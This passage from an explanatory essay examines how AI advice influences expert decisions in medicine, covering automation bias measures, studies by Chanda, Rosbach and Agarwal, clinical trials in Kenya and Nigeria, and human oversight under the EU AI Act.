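The 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report has the same weakness. They counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for a certain DNA test. The AI led the experts to abandon a right answer in 38 of 560 estimates, but the 560 include every image on which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If experts with a right answer had received wrong advice only 100 times, the rate for those cases would be 38%.

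On this yes-or-no measure, the AI also did more harm than good, because it corrected only 29 estimates, but the experts' average error still fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. An estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing 25%, and a small change can move another across it. Whether estimates cross 25% matters more to a laboratory that only needs to know if a sample qualifies for the test.

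### Would the physicians have changed their answers anyway?

Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so, as they acknowledge, they can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of a second look. But a second look alone seems to have made little difference. Physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and none of the 44 they gave when the AI was also wrong.

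If a second look alone corrected 10% of wrong answers, we would expect about four corrections among those 44, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1%. This isn't conclusive, because questions that both a physician and an AI get wrong are probably harder than average, and the AI's wrong answer may have distracted physicians who would otherwise have corrected themselves.

The physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but the AI was wrong in only 17 of these cases. In the other six, they abandoned a right answer that the AI had just endorsed, perhaps because weak citations put them off or because they made a slip. Attributing all 23 changes to wrong advice would overstate its effect by about a third.

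### How citations changed both rates

Before giving a final answer, each physician judged whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer. This judgement greatly affected both rates.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

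When physicians saw no support, they gave up their own answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but in only 8% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. When they saw support, the figures were 77% and 65%. Apparent support made them much more willing to switch, but not much better at switching only when they should. The overall retention rate of 65% doesn't show this because it averages cases with and without apparent support.

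These figures do not prove that citations caused the physicians to switch. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer. A physician who already found that answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a passage supported it, even though the instructions asked for a separate judgement. The gap in retention is too large to dismiss as chance, but it comes from only 48 decisions. An experiment that attached different citations to the same wrong answer would show whether the citations caused the switches.

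### Why experts can look less susceptible than they are

Suppose experts and laypeople both switch to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements, but experts disagree with the AI in 10% of cases and laypeople in 35%. The AI then changes 4% of the experts' decisions (0.10 × 0.40) and 14% of the laypeople's (0.35 × 0.40). Comparing only these percentages would make experts seem less than a third as susceptible as laypeople, when the difference comes entirely from how often each group disagrees with the AI.

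The 4% is still the right number for a hospital that wants to know how many diagnoses will change when it installs the AI, but the hospital can't use it to predict how an expert will behave when the AI contradicts her.

Counting only disagreements removes this problem, as it did for the chess players who already agreed with the master's answers, but the switching rate still depends on how often the disputed advice is wrong. Imagine 100 yes-or-no cases, of which the AI gets 90 right. Experts disagree with it on ten and are right on six of those. Laypeople disagree with it on 35 and are right on five. When they disagree with the AI, both groups adopt correct advice 50% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. On average, the experts switch in 3.2 of their ten disagreements (32%) and the laypeople in 16 of their 35 (46%). The experts switch less often only because a larger share of the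 advice they disagree with is wrong.

Even separate adoption and retention rates cover different kinds of cases for laypeople and experts, because each group's own answers determine which cases count. On a yes-or-no question, a layperson who guesses is right half the time and has little reason to defend her answer. Suppose everyone keeps 90% of the right answers they know and 40% of the ones they guessed. If laypeople knew 40% of their right answers and experts knew 90%, the laypeople's retention rate would be 60% and the experts' 85%.

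That gap is real and matters to anyone choosing who should check an AI. But it comes from how much each group knew, not from a difference in how they treat an AI that contradicts something they know. To separate these two explanations, researchers can ask people how confident they are in their answers before showing the advice, then compare answers that people gave to the same cases with similar confidence.

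Accuracy also has limits that can distort a comparison. If AI advice raises experts from 90% to 95% and laypeople from 60% to 75%, laypeople gain three times as many points, but experts eliminate a larger share of their errors (half, compared with three eighths). People who start with very few right answers, like the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' study of skin conditions, have few to lose. Adoption and retention rates can reach their limits too. If the AI's mistakes are absurd, both groups will reject nearly all of them, and the experiment will show no difference even if a large one exists for plausible mistakes. A small trial run can show whether the cases are too easy or too hard for either group.

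Probabilities have a similar problem near 0% and 100%. An expert who moves from 47% to 53% and one who moves from 6% to 12% have both moved six points, but the first has raised the estimated odds of disease by about a quarter and the second has more than doubled them. Odds are the better scale when the decision depends on whether a rare but dangerous disease is likely enough to test for.

### Comparing the observed weight with the best one

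None of these measures shows whether experts moved as far as they should have. Agarwal and colleagues tried to determine this for professional radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain.

The potential gain in accuracy was meaningful. The researchers scored accuracy by how often a patient with a finding received a higher probability than a patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.85. The best combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction scored 0.88, which would beat 86% of the radiologists.

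To find out what went wrong, the researchers used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients both with and without AI. They fitted a model of how people revise their beliefs, which the economist David Grether developed in 1980:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(AI's evidence)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds of disease without AI. The AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if not. A radiologist who combined the information perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the evidence the AI added to what she already knew. Agarwal and colleagues call it "automation neglect" when b is smaller than d, and "automation bias" when b is larger. Their use of "automation bias" is narrower than usual because it refers to the weight people give the AI, not to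 whether they check it.

The estimates were 0.88 for d and 0.26 for b. If the AI's evidence is fully separate from hers, the radiologist at 40% who sees an AI prediction of 80% should move to about 73%. With the estimated weights, her odds of 2 to 3 and the AI's evidence of 4 combine to (2/3)^0.88 × 4^0.26, or about 1 to 1, which is 50%.

She should not always move further, however. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. If the prediction is based mostly on the same shadow that she noticed, it may justify multiplying her odds of 2 to 3 by only 1.5. That also gives 50%, so her two errors cancel out. If the prediction adds no evidence, she should stay at 40%, and even her cautious move is too large.

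### When the AI's evidence points the other way

Ignoring the overlap can also make a radiologist revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease and the AI gives a particular patient a 20% probability of having it. Taken alone, this is a reason for more concern. But the radiologist has seen a striking shadow, and the AI usually gives 60% for shadows like it. The unusually low figure suggests that this shadow is more likely to be harmless than others like it, so she should lower her estimate, but she will raise it if she treats the 20% as separate evidence.

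Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the two ways of counting the AI's evidence pointed in opposite directions in 22.5% of assessments. In these cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' error by 4.2 percentage points, whereas a perfect updater's error would have fallen by 8.5. In another 25.1% of assessments, treating the AI as independent led in the right direction without going too far, and the radiologists' error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, it led in the right direction but risked going too far, and error rose by 3.2 points. These effects almost cancel out, so the radiologists responded to a good AI but ended up no more accurate.

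The estimated weight depends on the model. The researchers also tried two models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. Both fitted the data much worse, and one gave an estimate for b of 0.53 instead of 0.26, but b was well below 1 in all three. These estimates describe radiologists as a group. Individuals varied a lot, and about 48% became more accurate with AI.

This model suggests that responding to a low b by training radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire, because a radiologist who is moving in the wrong direction would then move further. She would first need to learn when the AI's prediction gives her new information, which is much harder to teach.

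### When the AI agrees with an expert's mistake

Adoption and retention rates leave out every case in which the expert and the AI agree at the start. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, those cases include at least the 473 decisions on which both were right. But agreement can make an expert feel surer of an answer and so less likely to check it.

Changes in confidence can reveal an AI's influence even if an expert never changes an answer. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) measures influence as the average change in confidence after an adviser agrees minus the average change after the adviser disagrees. Suppose an expert's confidence averages 70% before she sees the AI's predictions, then rises to 85% when the AI agrees and falls to 60% when it disagrees. Her score is 15 − (−10), or 25 percentage points.

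The risk is greatest when the expert and the AI are both wrong. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) called this false confirmation and looked for it in the same experiment with 28 pathology experts. They selected estimates that were more than five points off both before and after the experts saw the AI's prediction. In 78 of these, the AI's prediction was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In the regression for these 78, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's first estimate 0.25. In 139 cases where the AI's prediction was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts' average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 in the first group and 3.24 in the second.

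The difference in weights is weak evidence. When two numbers are always close together, it is hard to tell from a regression which one the final estimate followed. The researchers also chose cases partly by the final estimate, and applied stricter conditions to the first group than to the second. The difference in confidence is easier to interpret, but the images on which the experts and the AI agreed may have looked easier. Comparing each expert's confidence in the same image before and after seeing the AI's prediction would be a better test.

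False confirmation could still do harm. Suppose 15% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, a pathologist estimates 30%, and the AI predicts 32%. She settles on 31%, a one-point change that no measure of switching would detect. But the sample has too few tumour cells for the DNA test, which may now miss a mutation, and she has less reason to count again because the AI's estimate was close to hers.

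Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study. Some of those errors would have remained without the AI, since people often stand by their first answer. Measuring how many would require a comparison group that reconsidered its diagnoses without AI.

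### Work the expert no longer does

Experts can also correct an AI's suggestions well but do less of their own work. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 clinicians who marked medical concepts, such as procedures, in patients' notes and matched each to a label from a large standard list. In one version of the software, an AI suggested labels. In another, it also marked concepts in the text before the clinician started.

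The clinicians generally learned when to rely on the AI and when to use their own judgement. But when the text was already marked, they accepted some passages that should not have been marked and added fewer annotations of their own.

Suppose a note contains ten concepts, and the AI marks seven of them along with one phrase that isn't a concept. A clinician deletes the wrong mark, keeps the seven right ones and adds none. She has handled every suggestion correctly, so her adoption and retention rates are both 100%. But if she would have found nine of the ten concepts in an unmarked note, the AI has caused her to miss two. Researchers can detect this loss only if they give some clinicians unmarked notes and count the concepts each group finds, as well as measuring how clinicians respond to the AI's suggestions.

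## Interpreting a result about experts

People often use a study of AI influence to draw conclusions about people or situations that the study did not include. Four such conclusions depend on experts being at least somewhat independent of AI predictions:

- Experts will move no further towards an AI's answer than laypeople do.
- Experts judge independently if a study finds no detectable effect of AI on them.
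- Everyone defers to an AI if even experts do.
- An AI's answer is more likely to be right if an expert agrees with it.

Any of these can be true, but each needs evidence that most studies don't provide.

### From laypeople to experts, and back

The weak form of the assumption is that AI predictions always move experts less than laypeople. If it is true, the effect on laypeople is an upper limit for the effect on experts, and a finding that experts defer implies that laypeople do too. Both conclusions fail for any kind of question where the weak form is false.

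The upper limit is most believable when both groups answer the same questions with the same advice, and the experts are more accurate on their own. It often fails when experts face harder questions. For example, if people's errors are independent of the AI's, laypeople whose typical error equals the AI's should move halfway to its answer, while specialists whose typical error is three times the AI's should move 90% of the way.

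To establish that the lay average is an upper limit on the expert average, researchers would need to test both groups on questions from the experts' own work, and the whole plausible range for the expert average would have to fall below the lay figure. If laypeople give advice an average weight of 0.40 and experts give it 0.30, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.45 for the experts, the experts may still be more susceptible. Even if the limit holds for the average expert, the most deferential expert in a department may exceed it.

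Studies of lay people are more useful for suggesting what causes deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Professionals dislike extra effort too, so a hospital has some reason to make corrections easy. The finding about attitudes may not apply to professionals. Vinas and colleagues found no significant relationship between doctors' general attitudes to AI and how closely they followed its labels, but with only 105 doctors they could easily have missed a modest one.

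The argument that "even experts" defer to AI predictions also relies on the assumption that experts resist those predictions more than other people do. The finding that experts defer is striking only to someone who expected them to resist, and it should make that person less sure of the assumption.

Experts may also have reasons to defer that laypeople lack. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the doctors whether anyone had validated the AI. They suspect the doctors assumed someone had, as they would with a new system at work. A layperson might not assume this. Among the Greek teachers who reviewed an AI's harsh grades, those confident with technology deferred more.

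Deference among experts is stronger evidence that other people would defer too when its cause is at least as strong in those people. If radiologists accept a false mark from the software because they are exhausted, equally exhausted people with less training probably would too. But if they accept it because the software has been right for two years, the result is weak evidence about first-time users.

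### When a study finds no effect

Chanda and colleagues found that physicians kept 65% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%. Physicians could therefore be abandoning as many as half of these answers or fewer than a quarter. If laypeople were known to keep 55%, the difference would not be statistically significant, but physicians could be anywhere from 4 points worse than laypeople to 23 points better.

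*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* shows how misleading "not significant" can be. Radiology residents chose the right category for 72.7% of breast cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 62.0% when it was wrong. The difference was 10.7 percentage points (95% interval −0.2 to 21.6), just missing statistical significance. This is weak evidence of independence, because the interval includes the possibility that wrong estimates lowered the residents' accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The same residents' decisions about what to do next were right in 84.0% of cases with right estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones, a significant difference.

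An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. Small studies rarely contradict it, so they tend to make experts look independent. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any effect is small. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would ignore. They claim equivalence only if the data rule out effects beyond the margin in both directions, which in the usual version means that the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin.

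If only harm matters, researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a result is worse by more than a set margin. Chanda and colleagues used one to check that adding a citation system to AI models did not make them less accurate. They set a margin of one percentage point and asked each model 2,207 questions with and without the system. GPT-5's accuracy went from 92.7% to 93.0%, and the interval for the change ran from −0.7 to 1.2 points, which ruled out a loss of more than one point. Asking specialists that many questions twice would cost far more than asking software.

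For an equivalence test that compares two separate sets of answers, the number of cases needed in each set is roughly

n = 17.1 × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the expected proportion of correct answers and δ is the margin. The constant 17.1 gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true effect is zero.

Suppose physicians who reconsider a right answer without AI keep it 95% of the time, and researchers want to show that wrong AI advice changes this rate by less than five percentage points. They need 17.1 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.05², or about 325 cases in which a physician was right and the AI was wrong. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the study by Chanda and colleagues met both conditions. At that rate, 325 cases would take about 5,000 decisions, or some 310 physicians answering 16 questions each. The researchers would also need about 325 cases in which physicians reconsidered right answers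 to comparable questions without AI.

A margin of ten points would require about 81 cases in each set, but researchers could then call experts independent even if wrong advice made them give up nearly one right answer in ten. Halving the margin from five points to 2.5 would raise the number to about 1,300. These are minimum figures. If wrong advice lowers retention by two points, showing that the effect is under five takes more than twice as many cases. Researchers also need more if each physician supplies many cases, because one very deferential physician then affects many of the answers.

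Passing the test would show that the AI had little net effect on that measure, for those experts and that kind of advice. The AI could still have changed individual judgements, because helpful and harmful changes can cancel out.

In a trial at real clinics, AI influenced clinicians in ways that an outcome measure did not show. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports this randomised trial, which took place at 16 Kenyan clinics belonging to the company Penda Health. The clinics' 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, worked with or without AI Consult, a tool that checks their records during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians,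 the estimate slightly favoured the AI, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

This result does not show that the clinicians judged independently. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its most serious warnings, and found that clinicians had fully followed 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%. The alerts probably changed many decisions, but either did not change how many treatments failed or changed it too little for the trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence that care with AI is equally safe. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

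### What an expert's agreement adds

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. An expert who never sees its answers gets 85 right, and her errors are independent of the AI's. They are both right on 68 questions and both wrong on three. When they agree, they are right 68 times out of 71, or 96%, so her agreement is good evidence for the AI's answer.

The expert agrees with 85% of the AI's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of her agreement is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The odds that the AI is right start at 4 to 1, and her agreement raises them to about 23 to 1.

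Now suppose she copies the AI's answer half the time and judges independently the other half. She agrees with 92.5% of its right answers (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85) and 57.5% of its wrong ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15). The likelihood ratio falls to 1.6, and the answers they agree on are right only 87% of the time.

| Share of answers she copies | How often they agree | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Accuracy when they agree |
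|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 5.7 | 96% |
| 10% | 74% | 3.7 | 94% |
| 25% | 78% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 50% | 86% | 1.6 | 87% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 80% |

If experts copy the AI's answers even occasionally, their agreement becomes a much weaker check on the AI, because an expert judging independently rarely agrees with a wrong answer. An institution that tracked only the agreement rate would see it rise as copying weakened the check.

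If she copies at random, her disagreements are as informative as they would be without copying. She disagrees half as often, on 14.5% of questions instead of 29%, but she is still right in 59% of the disagreements. An organisation that suspects copying should therefore discount experts' approvals much more heavily than their objections. The result is less reassuring if she copies mainly on difficult cases, since those are often where a check matters most.

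Hiding the AI's answers prevents copying but not shared mistakes. Suppose the expert never sees the AI's answers and still gets 85 of the 100 questions right, but makes the same mistake as the AI on ten of the 20 it gets wrong. The expert and the AI then agree on 75 right answers and ten wrong ones, so their agreed answers are right only 88% of the time, which is almost as bad as when the expert copies half the time.

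To judge whether they can rely on agreement between experts and the AI, researchers therefore need to know how often experts agree with the AI's wrong answers under normal working conditions. They can estimate this from cases with reliable reference answers. They need to find out how much of this agreement comes from copying rather than shared mistakes only if they want to reduce it.

Agreement between experts who use AI is hard to interpret. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* studied children with brittle bone disease and found that agreement between radiologists about each examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI. They may have agreed more because it corrected their mistakes or because they copied the same answers. Their objections were informative, however, because when at least five radiologists contradicted the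 AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. A single radiologist's objection would presumably be less reliable.

Experts can also treat the AI's agreement as support for their own answers. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 50.8% of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If the AI's agreement makes a radiologist more confident, and the radiologist's confidence then makes the hospital more confident, the hospital has counted the same evidence twice.

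### From the experiment to the workplace

Deployed AI often makes fewer mistakes than the AI in experiments. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. Sánchez cautions against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. In the Kenyan trial, the experts judged only 42 of the 1,000 red alerts to be at all unsafe or inappropriate.

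People may stop looking for mistakes when mistakes are rare. Suppose that 30% of the AI's advice is wrong in an experiment, and doctors abandon 40% of their right answers when the AI contradicts them. At work, only 4% of the advice is wrong, but the doctors are less watchful and abandon 60%. For every 1,000 cases they would have got right without the AI, they abandon 120 right answers in the experiment and 24 at work. The experiment therefore underestimates how likely each AI mistake is to mislead a doctor, but gives five times too high a figure for the total number of right answers lost.

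Some deployed systems often raise false alarms. Only 18.5% of the radiologists in the haemorrhage survey said that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Doctors who see constant false alarms may learn to dismiss correct alarms too, so they could look more responsive to the AI in an experiment with few false alarms than they would be at work.

Real stakes give experts a reason to check an AI's advice carefully, but they can also encourage deference if rejecting the advice carries more legal risk than following it. An experiment without real consequences could therefore overstate or understate the AI's influence. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that came close to normal practice without putting patients at risk. At two Nigerian clinics, 21 community health workers examined real patients and wrote care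 plans, then revised them after seeing a language model's feedback. A physician examined each patient separately and provided the treatment, so the health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans.

The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly more likely than chance to choose those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. They changed prescriptions in 54% of cases and said that the model had helped them provide better care in 95%. They reported errors by the model after only 0.5% of visits, although more than half said in a final survey that its feedback contained errors. The form required them to explain any error they reported, which probably discouraged reporting. Their training lasted three years and focused on basic and preventive care, so physicians might have chosen better among the recommendations.

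Time pressure is easier to reproduce than real stakes, but many experiments leave it out. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study in which time pressure made people rely more on automation when matching faces. In the Kenyan trial, half the consultations took 11 minutes or less. A clinician with so little time may follow an AI or ignore it, depending on which is quicker.

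The history of AI Consult shows how much software design matters. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that worked only when a clinician clicked a button. The paper is by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. Clinicians used this early version in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and to make clinicians acknowledge red alerts before continuing. An experiment with the first version would have been a poor guide to the effect of the second, even with the same clinicians.

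Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits handled by clinicians with and without the new version. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In that group, the share of visits that the tool initially rated red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The researchers concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid problems before the tool pointed them out. The clinicians may have become better at their work, or just better at writing records that the tool wouldn't rate red. Either way, repeated use had changed the judgements they made before seeing the tool's advice.

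Feedback at work is usually slower and less clear than in an experiment. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Even with immediate feedback, the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study didn't work out that the AI's labels were meaningless, so experience alone may not teach experts which of an AI's answers to reject.

An organisation can partly check whether an experiment's result applies to its own staff by testing them after they have used the AI for several months. The test should use realistic cases, normal time limits and the current version of the software. A good AI rarely makes mistakes, so the organisation may have to add known errors to the test, and staff could then catch a larger share of errors than they would at work.

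### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers interpret, override and stop them, and remain aware of automation bias.

This duty does not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered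 only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use an older diagnostic system for years after 2028 without Article 14 applying to it.

The AI Act names automation bias as a problem, so it doesn't assume that people are immune to AI influence. But it relies on them to resist that influence well enough to correct the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the text requires companies to enable awareness of the bias, not to reduce it. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had been trained in AI and still did worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong.

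Responsibility is also divided awkwardly. The duty concerning automation bias falls on the system's supplier, which controls the design and instructions. The organisation using the system controls workloads and staffing, which also affect the bias. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation's duty should include awareness of the bias where it controls the causes. They also warn that efforts to prevent over-reliance could lead people to reject too many good answers.

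Breaches would be hard to prove. A single mistaken approval rarely shows automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake alone. People may sometimes disagree about the right answer, such as whether a shortlist of job candidates is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at what overseers were told about the bias, or at how quickly they approved decisions. An organisation that recorded some overseers' answers before showing them the AI's would have much better evidence.

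The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Working separately should limit how much the verifiers influence each other, but they are all checking the same AI answer.

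With the accuracy figures from the earlier example, agreement from two fully independent verifiers would raise the chance that the AI was right from 80% to about 99%. If each verifier copied the AI half the time, the figure would be 91%, lower than the 96% from one independent expert. Real identification systems have different error rates, but adding a second verifier is still a poor substitute for having the first judge independently.

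### When experts evaluate AI

AI developers and their customers often ask experts to judge whether an AI's answers are correct. This is cheaper than having the experts solve each problem themselves, but seeing the AI's answer can influence their judgement. For example, an expert who would have reached a different diagnosis alone may find the AI's convincing and mark it correct.

Finding no unsafe advice in a sample can also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. When reviewers find no events in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or about 3% here. At 1,000 visits a day, that could mean up to about 30 unsafe answers daily. The limit would be higher if the reviewers had missed some unsafe advice because the AI explained it well.

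Hiding which work involved AI helps keep reviewers' beliefs about its source from affecting their ratings. In the Nigerian study, physicians tended to rate a care plan more favourably when they believed AI had contributed to it. But reviewers who don't know the source can still be influenced by the content.

Abaluck and colleagues found that the estimated effect of AI assistance also depended on who reviewed the plans. For 59 selected patients, AI assistance reduced the share of plans containing errors by 15.8 percentage points according to academic physicians who read only the written records. According to the physicians who had examined the same patients, the reduction was 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The AI may have improved how the plans read more than the care they proposed. However, the academic physicians had more training and may have been better at recognising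 long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure.

Similarly, experts in the Kenyan trial gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded by clinicians who had AI, but the trial detected no reduction in treatment failures. Expert ratings are reasonable evidence about the quality of written work. To support a claim about patients, evaluators need test results or outcomes, or at least experts who examined the patients without seeing the AI's answers.

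### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments use as a summary of the evidence. The report concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and people's accountability. It doesn't list expertise among these factors. This fits the mixed results of studies that compare experts with laypeople, though the report doesn't compare the two groups itself.

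Bengio and colleagues cite a study as evidence that AI can weaken skills, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. The figure matches the drop of six percentage points in the Polish colonoscopy study. That drop is a relative fall of about a fifth, and may partly have had other causes.

The report suggests making people more accountable for their decisions and periodically testing whether employees rely on AI too much. It also says researchers have little access to data on how people use AI in practice, and there are few long-term studies. Some researchers worry that weaker decision-making skills could eventually leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, but the report calls this highly speculative.
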